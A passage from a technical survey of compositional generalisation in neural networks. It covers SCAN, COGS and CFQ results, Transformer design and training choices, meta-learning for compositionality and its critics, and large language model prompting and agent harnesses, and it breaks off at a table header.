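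Results on real language were mixed. On GeoQuery questions that required new query patterns, accuracy rose from 39 to 49 per cent when the queries were in SQL, a standard database language. On a similar dataset, SCHOLAR, it stayed at 3 per cent, probably because the queries there reuse fewer parts. Andreas checked 100 of the new GeoQuery examples and found that 98 had the right query. Of 100 new sentences made from English Wikipedia, including one that described an ancient stone monument as "now in the night sky", only 51 made sense.

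Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*, had a program work out a whole grammar from the training set. It starts with one rule for each example and then looks for more general rules that make the others unnecessary. For instance, if it has

jump → JUMP
jump and X → JUMP X,

it can replace the second rule with "Y and X → Y X". A score balances the size of the grammar against its fit to the data. For SCAN, the program ended up with 20 rules. Unlike Andreas's swaps, these rules can apply to their own results, so they can build longer and longer commands.

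Qiu and colleagues generated 100,000 examples from each grammar, then fine-tuned T5, a pretrained Transformer, on these and the original data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | T5 alone | With Andreas's swaps | With the grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "turn left" | 62.0 | 57.6 | 100.0 |
| SCAN, length | 14.4 | 10.5 | 99.2 |
| SCAN, highest divergence | 15.4 | 22.8 | 99.4 |
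| COGS, without variables | 89.8 | Not tested | 99.5 |
| GeoQuery, new query patterns | 84.8 | 82.8 | 89.3 |
| GeoQuery, length | 41.8 | 45.8 | 67.8 |
| Requests that combine two domains | 34.7 | Not tested | 51.6 |

The SCAN scores show that the grammar generalised, but they are weak evidence that T5 did. SCAN is so small that the 100,000 generated examples probably included many of the test commands. The last row is more informative because it covers requests like "create an event with my manager", which involve both a calendar and a staff directory, and T5 saw only eight such combinations in the original training data. The grammar could analyse only 6.6 per cent of the test requests. On the others, T5's accuracy still rose from 33.4 to 50.1 per cent, so T5 learned something from the generated examples that went beyond the grammar.

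Li notes that researchers have used these methods mainly for language, because words are easier to exchange than the pixels of a picture.

### Positions, scaling and stopping

In 2021 two teams found that ordinary Transformers could do much better on several tests without any new data. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) compared their best results with the Transformer results that earlier researchers had reported.

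| Test | Earlier result | Csordás and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PCFG SET, new pairs of functions | 72% | 96% |
| PCFG SET, more functions than in training | 50% | 85% |
| COGS | 35% | 81% |
| SCAN, training on up to 26 actions | 0% | 100% |
| SCAN, training on up to 22 actions | 0% | 20% |
| CFQ, highest divergence | 19% | 20% |

One of the changes Csordás and colleagues made was to replace absolute positions with relative ones. A standard Transformer adds to each word a vector for its absolute position, such as seventh, whereas relative positions represent how far apart two words are. With absolute positions, a network tends to learn where the training sequences ended and to stop there in the test as well. Relative positions largely removed this problem on SCAN. The network still scored only 20 per cent on the original length split, which trains on up to 22 actions, but 80 per cent of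 that split's test commands also contain combinations that are missing from training. The score matches the share of test commands without such combinations.

A Transformer adds the position vector to the word vector, so if one is much larger, it can obscure the other. The usual practice is to multiply word vectors by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. If d is 512, this makes them about 23 times larger. Csordás and colleagues also tried leaving the vectors unscaled, and tried dividing the position vectors by √d.

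| Scaling | COGS, ordinary sentences | COGS, new kinds | PCFG SET, ordinary instructions | PCFG SET, more functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger word vectors | 100% | 78% | 92% | 47% |
| None | 100% | 62% | 97% | 63% |
| Smaller position vectors | 100% | 80% | 96% | 65% |

The COGS results show why earlier researchers had missed these improvements. Researchers usually choose settings using a validation set, which contains examples held out of training but drawn from the same distribution. Models with each of the three kinds of scaling got every ordinary COGS sentence right, so a validation set of such sentences could not show which kind worked best on new combinations.

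The validation set also determined when training stopped. Kim and Linzen had ended training on COGS once the network stopped improving on ordinary sentences, but its accuracy on new kinds of sentence was often still rising. When Csordás and colleagues removed this stopping rule from Kim and Linzen's program and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 35 to 65 per cent. The original setup was also very unstable, and changing the random seed for the starting weights from 1 to 2 reduced accuracy to 2.5 per cent. On PCFG SET, training for almost ten times as long accounted for more than half of the improvement on new pairs of functions.

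Even a validation set of new combinations can mislead researchers who use the wrong measure. Training programs often track the loss, which is −ln p for each answer, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct output. For example, p might rise from 0.4 to 0.99 for one question, turning a wrong answer into a right one, and fall from 0.1 to 0.001 for another that was already wrong. The first change lowers the loss by 0.9 and the second raises it by 4.6, so the total loss rises by 3.7 even though accuracy has improved. Csordás and colleagues found this pattern on COGS and CFQ.

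Choosing settings by their test scores would avoid these problems, but the settings might then suit only that test. Csordás and colleagues proposed that every dataset have a separate validation set of new combinations. They had none for COGS and studied the test set instead, so their figures may be slightly too high.

*Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) tested design choices for small Transformers, without pretraining, on twelve tasks. Average accuracy was 13.7 per cent with absolute position encodings and 35.4 per cent with the best relative ones. It reached 40.3 per cent when the network could also copy symbols directly from its input. The best design, a larger network that used the same weights in every layer, averaged 52.7 per cent. Sharing weights makes sense for tasks like PCFG SET, because a layer that has learned to reverse a string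 can then do so at any stage of the calculation.

The effect of a network's design varied widely between tasks. After training on sums with numbers of up to eight digits, the standard network solved 0.5 per cent of sums with nine or ten digits, while one that encoded relative positions solved 98.8 per cent. On SCAN's "jump" split, no design scored more than 1.7 per cent. Ontañón and colleagues could not reproduce some of their own results in a second software library until they matched its default settings to those of the first.

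### Pretraining and the form of the output

Pretraining solved the "jump" split. Furrer and colleagues trained the smallest version of T5 on SCAN and CFQ with and without its pretrained weights. They compared this small model with the largest version and with specialised designs, including Li, Zhao and colleagues' network, which represents words separately from their order.

| Network | "Jump" | "Around right" | Length | SCAN, highest divergence | CFQ, highest divergence |
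|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small T5, not pretrained | 1.4% | 5.3% | 19.4% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Small T5, pretrained | 84.1% | 31.8% | 10.9% | 6.9% | 28.0% |
| Largest T5, pretrained | 98.3% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 9.1% | 40.9% |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | 98.8% | 83.2% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 7.1% |

Furrer and colleagues suggested that pretraining mainly helps a network substitute similar words, because it gives them similar vectors. That would explain why it helped so much on the "jump" split but not on the length split. The specialised design was better than pretraining on most of the simpler SCAN splits, but pretraining also helped on CFQ.

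Changing the form of the answers turned out to help more on CFQ than making the network larger. A CFQ query lists every fact separately, so "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" becomes four conditions:

M0 directed M2. M1 directed M2. M0 directed M3. M1 directed M3.

Furrer and colleagues had the largest T5 write a simplified query, such as {M0, M1} directed {M2, M3}, which an ordinary program expanded into the full query. Using this simplified form, called an intermediate representation, raised accuracy only from 40.9 to 42.1 per cent.

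In *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Pre-trained Models Using Intermediate Representations*, Herzig, Shaw and colleagues (2021) achieved much larger gains with the idea. They grouped the queries' conditions differently, shortened names and added brackets, which raised the accuracy of T5-base, a medium-sized version of T5, from 34.6 to 60.8 per cent. They also made a sketch of each query by replacing the names and variables with a placeholder. A second network then wrote the full query from the question and the sketch. Together, the two methods raised the accuracy of a version of T5 with three billion weights from 49.5 to 83.8 per cent.

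The new format worked best with pretraining. For the small T5 on CFQ, pretraining alone raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and the new format alone raised it by 1.8, but the two together raised it by 27.1. On three datasets of questions paired with SQL queries, the new format lowered accuracy unless the network was pretrained.

For SCAN, Herzig and colleagues added brackets to the actions. "Jump opposite right and turn opposite left twice" became

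(RTURN RTURN JUMP) ((LTURN LTURN) (LTURN LTURN)).

T5-base then scored 100 per cent on "turn left", up from 66.1, and 54.7 per cent on the length split, up from 14.5. However, the brackets came from a grammar that relates commands to actions, and they show which actions belong together, so the network no longer had to learn that structure from the actions alone. Herzig and colleagues acknowledged that someone has to design a new format for each formal language, though one design worked for all three SQL datasets.

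### Earlier failures reconsidered

Transformers did far better on COGS once they trained for longer with different settings. Kim and Linzen had been wrong, for Transformers, to conclude that high accuracy was "beyond the capacity of models that we tested". Short training also lowered the early scores on PCFG SET. A low score therefore shows only that one way of training a network failed, not that the network cannot generalise.

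In a 2018 experiment cited by Ontañón and colleagues, Adam Liška and colleagues trained 50,000 recurrent networks on a task that required recombination. Nearly all learned the training examples, but only about 2 per cent scored above 80 per cent on new combinations. The design could therefore support a general solution, but training rarely found one. This fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a network can be systematic even if nothing in its architecture ensures it.

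Better settings hardly reduced the failures on the "jump" split or on the CFQ questions with the highest divergence. *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) reports that most methods that were nearly perfect on "jump" scored below 10 per cent on SCAN's highest-divergence splits.

New sentence structures also remained difficult. Most of the tests in COGS are lexical, so a model could reach the 81 per cent that Csordás and colleagues reported while failing every structural test. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) reported accuracies below 10 per cent on these tests, even for sequence-to-sequence networks designed for COGS.

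Changing the output helped here too. Ontañón and colleagues had a network label each word with its role and the word it depended on, and a program assembled the logical form from the labels. The best version was right on 68 per cent of sentences with deeper chains of phrases like "on the table", 30 per cent of those with such a phrase attached to the subject, and 23 per cent of those with more deeply nested clauses. Their ordinary networks had scored almost zero on all three. Ontañón and colleagues suggested that these networks might analyse the sentence correctly but have trouble writing out the answer.

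Later work has revised some of the advice but kept the general lessons. *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization* (2024) got better results than Andreas's swaps by generating new logical forms and queries instead of exchanging fragments of existing examples. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) describes a 2023 study of decoder-only Transformers, the design behind most current language models. In that study, models without position vectors did better on SCAN and on copying and reversing strings than models with any of the usual kinds. A decoder can still learn about word order without position vectors because each word receives information only from the words before it.

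## Meta-learning for compositionality, 2019 to 2026

An ordinary network trained on SCAN can store the meaning of "walk" in its weights, because "walk" means WALK in every example. Lake (2019) prevented this in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* by changing the meanings of the verbs from one small task, or episode, to the next. In one episode "walk" might mean JUMP, so that "walk twice" is JUMP JUMP, and in the next it might mean LOOK. Memorising a meaning for "walk" no longer helps, so the network has to work it out from the examples in each episode. Training a network on many small tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one is called meta-learning.

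### Verbs that change their meaning

Each of Lake's episodes had 20 study items, which were commands shown with their actions, and 20 queries for the network to answer. The network was an LSTM encoder and decoder with an added memory, which stored each study command as a vector K and its actions as a vector V. For each word of a query, the memory returned

a₁V₁ + a₂V₂ + … + aₙVₙ,

where aᵢ is large if the encoder's state at that word resembles Kᵢ. A query containing "jump" could therefore retrieve the action that went with "jump" in that episode. The weights changed only during training, so in the test the network could find out what the verbs meant only from its memory.

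There are 4! = 24 ways to pair four verbs with four actions. Lake trained the network on 23 of them and held out the correct one for the test, in which the memory contained only the four one-word commands. The network got 99.95 per cent of the "jump" split right. With ordinary training and no memory, it got 0.03 per cent.

However, "jump" means JUMP in five of the 23 training pairings, so the network had practised some of the test answers. In a stricter version, Lake added 20 verbs and 20 actions and never paired "jump" with JUMP in training. The score fell only to 98.71 per cent, while an ordinary network trained with the extra verbs scored 12.26 per cent. A similar procedure solved "around right" but reached only 16.64 per cent on the length split.

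Lake acknowledged that the network could assign new meanings only to words that appeared in training, and only by choosing among familiar actions. The network therefore did not meet Marcus's demand that a network extend a rule beyond its training space. In *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize*, Conklin, Wang and colleagues (2021) improved results on SCAN and COGS with another form of meta-learning, which builds pairs of tasks by sampling from the existing training data.

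### Invented words and coloured discs

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023), Lake and Baroni changed the rules as well as the words from one episode to the next. The instructions were in an invented language, and the answer to each was a row of coloured discs. The real task had 14 study items, and this shorter example uses the same rules.

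| | Instruction | Discs |
|---|---|---|
| Study items | dax | RED |
| | wif | GREEN |
| | lug | BLUE |
| | zup | YELLOW |
| | dax fep | RED RED RED |
| | wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN |
| | dax kiki lug | BLUE RED |
| | wif blicket dax kiki lug | BLUE GREEN RED GREEN |
| Query | zup blicket wif kiki dax fep | ? |

"Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, and "kiki" swaps whatever is on its left with whatever is on its right. The last study item shows that "kiki" applies after "blicket". In the query, "zup blicket wif" gives YELLOW GREEN YELLOW and "dax fep" gives RED RED RED. "Kiki" swaps them, so the answer is RED RED RED YELLOW GREEN YELLOW. Like "jump" in SCAN, "zup" appears only on its own in the study items.

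The network receives the query and all the study items as one string, with one marker between items and another between each instruction and its discs. If a slash and an equals sign stand for these markers, a very short input looks like this:

zup fep / dax = RED / zup = YELLOW / dax fep = RED RED RED

A standard Transformer with 1.4 million weights reads the string and writes out the discs. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with four colour words and three randomly generated function words, and held out the rules in the example above for the test. During training, the network also had to reproduce the discs for each study item. They called the procedure meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC.

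### People and models compared

Lake and Baroni gave the task to 25 people online, who could see the study items while answering ten queries. The participants were right 80.7 per cent of the time overall, and 72.5 per cent of the time when the answer was longer than any in the study items. In about a quarter of their errors, they gave one disc for each word, as if "fep" were a colour.

Lake and Baroni replaced about a fifth of the correct answers in the network's training data with the kinds of errors people make, so that the network would make them too. In the best run, the network's most probable answer was right for every query. When they instead sampled answers according to the network's probabilities, 82.4 per cent were right, close to the human figure.

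In a second task, 29 other people guessed the discs for seven instructions without seeing any study items. Most gave each word its own colour and kept the colours in the order of the words.

Lake and Baroni then compared how well seven models predicted people's answers. Each model's score is a log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to those answers. Scores closer to zero are better. Random guessing scored −1,926.5 on the first task and −1,547.0 on the second.

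| Model | With study items | Without study items |
|---|---|---|
| Program with the correct rules and random slips | −538.8 | Not tested |
| Program with human-like errors | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| Transformer without meta-learning | −1,264.7 | Not tested |
| MLC, trained only to copy study items | −1,586.4 | −1,341.4 |
| MLC, trained on correct answers | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| MLC, trained with human-like errors | −358.1 | −693.1 |
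| MLC, trained on both tasks together | −349.2 | −635.7 |

On the first task, MLC with human-like errors did no better than a program that had the correct rules and made the same kinds of error. On the second, it did much better than the program, but it had trained on other participants' guesses. The match with human errors is therefore weak evidence about where those errors come from. The correct answers are more impressive, because a Transformer trained in the ordinary way on the 14 study items got none of the queries right.

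Lake and Baroni also adapted MLC to SCAN and COGS by shuffling word meanings between episodes.

| Test | Transformer without meta-learning | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.00% | 99.94% |
| COGS, familiar words in new places | 93.92% | 99.13% |

MLC got nothing right on SCAN's length split or on the new sentence structures in COGS. Lake and Baroni also gave it a little help on COGS by occasionally replacing a common noun with a name during training, to prepare the network for tests that require such substitutions.

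Lake and Baroni wrote that they "successfully address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge", the 1988 argument that networks cannot explain the systematicity of thought. They said MLC should succeed when a new episode resembles those in training, but that it does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation absent from its training.

### Small changes to the test

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of MLC trained on correct answers, which Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. They kept the study items and changed only the query. Of 100 randomly generated queries, the model got 51 right under every pairing of words with colours and functions, 24 under some pairings and 25 under none.

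The model could answer "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", a query from the original test, but it often failed when the first "zup" became "dax". The change should not have made the query harder, since the study items show "dax" in combinations and "zup" only alone. The model gave the intended answer for 46 per cent of 4,320 pairings, and another 24 per cent of its answers fitted a different way of bracketing the words. Shuffling the study items raised the share of intended answers to 64 per cent.

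Accuracy on this query also depended on which colour "zup" stood for, although the rules treat all colours alike.

| Colour of the held-out word | Original order of study items | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 62% | 73% |
| Blue | 56% | 60% |
| Red | 54% | 76% |
| Purple | 50% | 69% |
| Pink | 38% | 67% |
| Yellow | 16% | 41% |

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed how many times "fep" repeats a colour. In training, function words had always produced between two and eight discs. The model could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, less reliably as the number approached eight, but it could not learn to repeat it once or nine times. It could not even reproduce the study items that showed these two rules, although the answers were in its input.

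Lake and Baroni's own condition predicts the failure at nine discs, because no answer in training had more than eight. The failure at one disc is also understandable, because the model had seen only function words that produce at least two discs, just as Marcus's network had seen only numbers ending in 0. But the failure to copy an answer that is in the input is harder to excuse.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also retrained the model with different mixtures of rules. In the original training, rules with long outputs were rarer than rules with short ones. When they made all lengths equally common, the model struggled to generalise at all. When they left out rules that produce four discs, it could not reliably repeat a colour four times, although its training included rules with shorter and longer outputs. They expected people to fill this gap easily but did not test this.

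Woydt, Wüst and colleagues had already questioned how new the test episodes were in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025). They found that, ignoring the particular words and colours, 179 of the 200 episodes Lake and Baroni had set aside for checking the model use a combination of function rules that also occurs in training. A model could therefore do well by putting new labels on familiar patterns.

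In the worst of these episodes, the model got 41 per cent of the answers right. One word meant "twice" and another meant "thrice", but the word for "twice" appeared in only one study item, which showed a colour followed by both words, with six discs as the answer. Other items showed that the word for "thrice" gives three discs, so the word for "twice" had to double them. The model often tripled them instead. Woydt and colleagues argued that a network should check its rules against the study items and correct them, whereas MLC trains it to answer in one pass.

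One bad episode out of 200 is weak evidence, but accuracy also fell as queries got longer. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, trained their own copy of the Transformer, which answered 95.2 per cent of the queries in those 200 episodes correctly. Even within the range of lengths used in training, its accuracy fell from 98.4 per cent for two-word queries to 64.5 per cent for eight-word ones.

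Willkomm and colleagues' most informative experiment used one function word that swaps its two sides and another that keeps them in order. The study items showed each word alone and the two together in both orders. The model could apply the swapping word three times in a row without error. When the two words alternated in a chain of three, it got at most 2.6 per cent of the answers right. Yet when they split these chains into an inner and an outer part and asked about each separately, the model got both right at least 98.8 per cent of the time.

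The rules and lengths in this experiment all fell within the range of the training episodes, so Lake and Baroni's condition does not explain the failure. This failure is probably the strongest evidence that the model had not learned a general ability to apply rules.

### Grid puzzles

MLC has also worked outside language. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles in which coloured objects change on a 10 × 10 grid. In one episode, an object's shape might make it rotate clockwise, its colour might make it move one cell to the right, and a certain neighbour might make it grow to the left. Twelve study items show these changes singly and in pairs. The query contains an object to which all three apply.

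A Transformer with 5.7 million weights, trained on about 83,000 episodes, solved 78.3 per cent of test puzzles that each combined three changes that never occurred together in training. Its average over four different splits of the data was 86.7 per cent. Three general-purpose language models from 2024 and early 2025 each solved less than 3 per cent of the test puzzles.

The comparison favours MLC because its small network, unlike the language models, had been trained on thousands of such puzzles. A language model with eight billion weights, trained on similar puzzles, solved 0.7 per cent, and 78.2 per cent after further training on the study items of the test episodes.

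Mondorf and colleagues also found that MLC could usually extend pairs of changes to a triple, but was much less successful at building the triple from single changes. Average accuracy fell from 86.7 to 75.3 per cent without the single changes among the study items, and to 21.0 per cent without the pairs. Results without the pairs varied widely between the four divisions.

### Was behaviour the question?

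Goodale and Mascarenhas make two separate objections to MLC. The first is that it behaves unsystematically, which their experiments support. The second is that even perfectly systematic behaviour would not have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically and asked why minds always do. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Lake and Baroni never say how their training guarantees systematicity or explains it when it appears.

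Better scores could answer the first complaint, but researchers disagree about whether they could help with the second. Woydt and colleagues think that a training method that reliably produced compositional abilities would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism, even though a single successful network would not. Russin and colleagues divide the challenge differently. They think behaviour can show whether networks are compositional at all, but that deciding whether they merely implement a classical system requires looking inside them.

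The evidence does not show that MLC is a reliable way to train systematic networks. Lake and Baroni's perfect score came from the best of ten runs, and the model they reported as perfectly systematic failed on many slightly different queries. A reliable method would at least supply part of what Chalmers, in 1993, thought connectionists lacked, an account of how networks come to be systematic.

Defenders of MLC can point out that people make mistakes too. Lake and Baroni's participants got almost a fifth of the answers wrong, and nobody has tested people on the new queries that the model failed. Cognitive scientists also distinguish competence (what someone knows) from performance (what they do on a given occasion). A tired person, for example, may misread a sentence despite knowing the rule for it.

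Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that they tested the version trained only on correct answers, which was supposed to represent competence. If the aim is to imitate people, including their mistakes, they think the work has little to do with the 1988 challenge. They add that MLC's proponents should test their models' generalisation much more thoroughly before declaring the challenge met. This seems fair, although it leaves the comparison with people open.

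Russin and colleagues question how general human compositionality is. They distinguish an outer loop of learning, which changes a network's weights during training, from an inner loop, in which the trained network works out an answer from the study items. A query can be unlike anything in the study items and still be a familiar kind of problem for a network that has practised thousands of episodes. People may likewise recombine freely only in areas for which evolution or experience has prepared them.

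Children don't learn from 100,000 episodes with invented grammars, and Lake and Baroni call their own procedure developmentally implausible. But Russin and colleagues suggest that ordinary text can provide similar practice. To predict the next word of a story, a language model may have to learn a made-up name or term from one sentence and use it in another. Pretraining on text would then be a kind of meta-learning that doesn't require specially designed episodes.

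Goodale and Mascarenhas think MLC is really a form of pretraining, because each episode is a single input string and the model cannot learn words outside its fixed vocabulary. They doubt that broader pretraining solves the problem, and cite Lake and Baroni's finding that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, got only 58 per cent of answers right on the disc task.

If people learn to be compositional through practice, older children should be better at it than younger ones. Russin and colleagues cite studies in which the ability to combine rules improved with age. They also note that language models train on far more text than anyone hears in a lifetime, so it is unclear whether a child's experience would be enough. Adults are hard to test fairly because researchers cannot easily rule out that they have met a similar problem before.

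## Large language models, from prompting to agents, 2022 to 2026

Large language models train on more web text than anyone could check, so nobody can tell which combinations it contains. Xu and colleagues call this problem combination leakage. SCAN's commands and answers have been public since 2018, and some models may well have trained on them, which would make a high score on the benchmark weaker evidence of recombination.

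Language models can also attempt a new task without further training, which would change their weights. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, gives a few worked examples followed by a new question, and the model continues the text with an answer. Researchers call this in-context learning. To test recombination, they choose examples that show every part of the question but not the combination. A prompt might contain "walk → WALK", "walk twice → WALK WALK" and "jump → JUMP", and end with "jump twice".

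### Larger models and longer prompts

By 2022, making language models larger had improved their performance on a wide range of tasks. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues investigated whether it also helped with new combinations in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2022). They fine-tuned versions of T5 with 60 million to 11 billion weights, and tried in-context learning with versions of Google's PaLM that had 8 billion to 540 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

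| Test | Fine-tuned, smallest T5 | Fine-tuned, largest T5 | In context, smallest PaLM | In context, largest PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, new kinds of sentence | 88.7 | 89.8 | 32.1 | 58.8 |
| CFQ, highest divergence | 27.8 | 36.7 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| GeoQuery, length | 40.3 | 38.5 | 28.8 | 57.9 |
| Requests that combine two domains | 15.8 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

Fine-tuned models gained little from size, except on CFQ. In-context learning improved steadily with size, but on most tests the largest PaLM still did worse than a fine-tuned model thousands of times smaller. The comparison put in-context learning at a disadvantage, because a CFQ prompt had room for only 12 to 15 examples on average, while the fine-tuned models trained on 95,743. In one check on CFQ, the examples contained every symbol of the correct answer for 77 per cent of the questions, but PaLM got only about a tenth of those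 right, so missing vocabulary was not the main problem.

Some errors became more common in larger models. For "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team", the smallest T5 model correctly looked up the team in the staff directory, while the largest created an event titled "Team Meeting" and invited nobody. It had followed the pattern of the single-domain requests that made up almost all of its training data.

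Qiu's team also tried prompt tuning, which trains 100 extra vectors placed in front of the input and leaves the network's weights unchanged. On the GeoQuery splits with the highest divergence, the largest T5 averaged 81 per cent with prompt tuning and 68 per cent with fine-tuning. This fits Patel and colleagues' result on SCAN, where a Transformer generalised much better if its second round of training could change only a few of its weights.

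### Least-to-most prompting

The same year, other researchers at Google got far better results by changing the prompt. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had the model break each problem into easier ones and solve these in order, adding each answer to the prompt before the next question. For SCAN, one prompt contained 8 examples of how to split a command, and another contained 14 examples of how to turn commands into actions. "Look around right thrice and walk twice" works out like this:

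| Question to the model | Answer |
|---|---|
| look right | RTURN LOOK |
| look around right | (RTURN LOOK) × 4 |
| look around right thrice | (RTURN LOOK) × 4 × 3 |
| walk twice | WALK × 2 |
| look around right thrice and walk twice | (RTURN LOOK) × 4 × 3, then WALK × 2 |

With least-to-most prompting, which splits each command into parts, a version of GPT-3 trained on program code got 99.7 per cent of the commands right on SCAN's length split. It got 16.2 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting, which used the same 14 examples and showed the reasoning that leads to each answer, but did not split the commands. The success of least-to-most prompting also depended on the model, since an earlier version scored only 60.7 per cent with it.

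The remaining 13 errors were slips in applying a rule. In one, the model correctly translated "run around right" as four repetitions, then wrote nine for "run around right thrice" instead of twelve.

The result needs careful interpretation because the researchers supplied much of the structure. They chose the 14 examples to cover the meaning of every SCAN command and showed the model where to split commands. The model also wrote "× 4 × 3" instead of listing 24 actions, and an ordinary program expanded the answer. Zhou's team found that the model could learn to do this expansion itself with 99.7 per cent accuracy, so the program's help matters less than the other two kinds.

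SCAN commands are also unusually easy to break into parts, because "walk twice" means the same thing wherever it occurs. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* that the translation of a phrase in CFQ can depend on the rest of the question. The phrase "art director" becomes one kind of database condition in a question about who art-directed a particular film and another in a question about art directors in general, so the model can't translate it in isolation.

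Drozdov's team had the model analyse the grammar of each question and used this to break it into a series of simpler but complete questions. A program then searched a pool of 1,000 training examples for between 4 and 35 that together covered the parts of the question. The method averaged 95 per cent on the CFQ splits with the highest divergence, where the best specialised network had scored below 91. It used about 1 per cent of the usual training data.

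### Knowing the parts but not the whole

Without such help, the models of the time often failed to combine steps they could do separately. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing GPT-3 models on questions that require two facts. For example, a model may correctly answer that Jane Austen wrote *Emma* and that Austen was born in 1775, but give the wrong year when asked when the author of *Emma* was born. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of examples in which a model gets both steps right separately but the combination wrong. If a model gets both facts right for 80 out of 100 questions but correctly answers only 50 of those 80, its gap is 30 per cent. The 2025 study also found the gap in newer models and in other tasks, such as giving the Spanish for a word's opposite.

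Models failed in a similar way on editing tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (2024), Llama models capitalised words or swapped them with nearly 90 per cent accuracy after seeing examples of each task. When they had to do both at once, accuracy fell to about 20 per cent or less. It rose to the level of the simple tasks when the prompt included examples of the combined task, so the models could evidently do both together, but not from separate examples of each.

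The best-known study of this kind is *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, which covered multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. It drew each problem as a graph in which every step depends on the results of earlier ones. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) gives an example of such steps for 904 × 74. The working multiplies each digit of 904 by 4, which gives 3,616, and then by 7, which gives 6,328. Shifting the second result one place and adding gives

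3,616 + 63,280 = 66,896.

This takes six single-digit products, plus carrying and adding. Two five-digit numbers need 25 products, and one wrong digit anywhere usually spoils the answer.

*Faith and Fate* concluded that the models matched pieces of a calculation to pieces they had met in training, and did not necessarily learn a general procedure. It also argued that errors build up quickly as problems grow. If every step is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, then a calculation of 100 steps comes out right with probability

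0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

With 0.9999 per step, the figure is 0.99. A model that follows a sound procedure but makes occasional errors can therefore score low on long problems, and a small improvement in accuracy per step can remove most of the failures.

Writing out the steps helps for two reasons. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each word. Once it has written an intermediate result, it can use that result as input and apply all its layers to the next step. The written result also turns an unfamiliar question into a familiar one. After writing "Jane Austen", the model only has to recall when Austen was born, a question that may have appeared many times in its training data.

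This also explains why the wording of the steps matters. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) describes a prompt that asks for the linking fact, inserts the answer into the second question, and then asks the original question again. The researchers had to supply the two smaller questions and left finding them automatically to later work.

### Learning to combine by reinforcement

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of reasoning without showing them examples. The model attempts a problem several times, and training increases the probability of the attempts that earned a reward, usually for a correct answer. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches models new skills or only makes them use existing ones more often.

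Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argued that models learn new skills by composing old ones. They taught a model invented functions that edit strings, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model could then handle new pairs of functions and chains longer than any in that training. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. Because the functions were invented, the model could not have seen the combinations on the web.

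*AgentCoMa* (2025) reports a contrasting result on everyday problems that each need one step of common sense and one of arithmetic. Models could usually do both steps separately but often failed the whole problem, and the gap was as large for models trained by reinforcement learning as for others. People without special expertise solved the whole problem about as often as they solved both steps. The two results are compatible, since Yuan's model had been trained to combine functions of one kind, whereas *AgentCoMa* requires combining two kinds of reasoning.

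### A program that divides the task

*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies agents, which are language models that work in a loop. The model writes a command, a surrounding program called a harness runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. Many harnesses add every command and result to the prompt, so a long task produces prompts unlike any in training.

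The Recursive Language Model (RLM), a harness that Zhang and Khattab helped design, stores a long text as a Python variable instead of putting it in the prompt. The main model, called the root, writes short programs that inspect the text and can send pieces of it to fresh calls of the same model. Each call then receives a short, ordinary input, even if the task as a whole is new. Zhang and colleagues call such tasks "locally in-distribution". They use the phrase loosely, for inputs that a model can reasonably handle, so it does not mean that anyone has checked the training data.

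In one example, the model has to determine which of two categories, such as questions about places and questions about people, is more common in a long list. During training, the root wrote a program that split a list of 787 questions into batches of 20, sent each batch to a fresh call for labelling, and counted the labels. In the test, it wrote nearly the same program for 6,374 questions. The number of calls rose from 41 to 321, but each call still had about 20 questions to label.

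Zhang's team used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 30 billion weights on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on longer versions. They trained only the root, not the model's work on the pieces. The table compares the RLM with the plain model, which received the whole text in its prompt. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | Length compared with training | Plain model, before → after | RLM, before → after |
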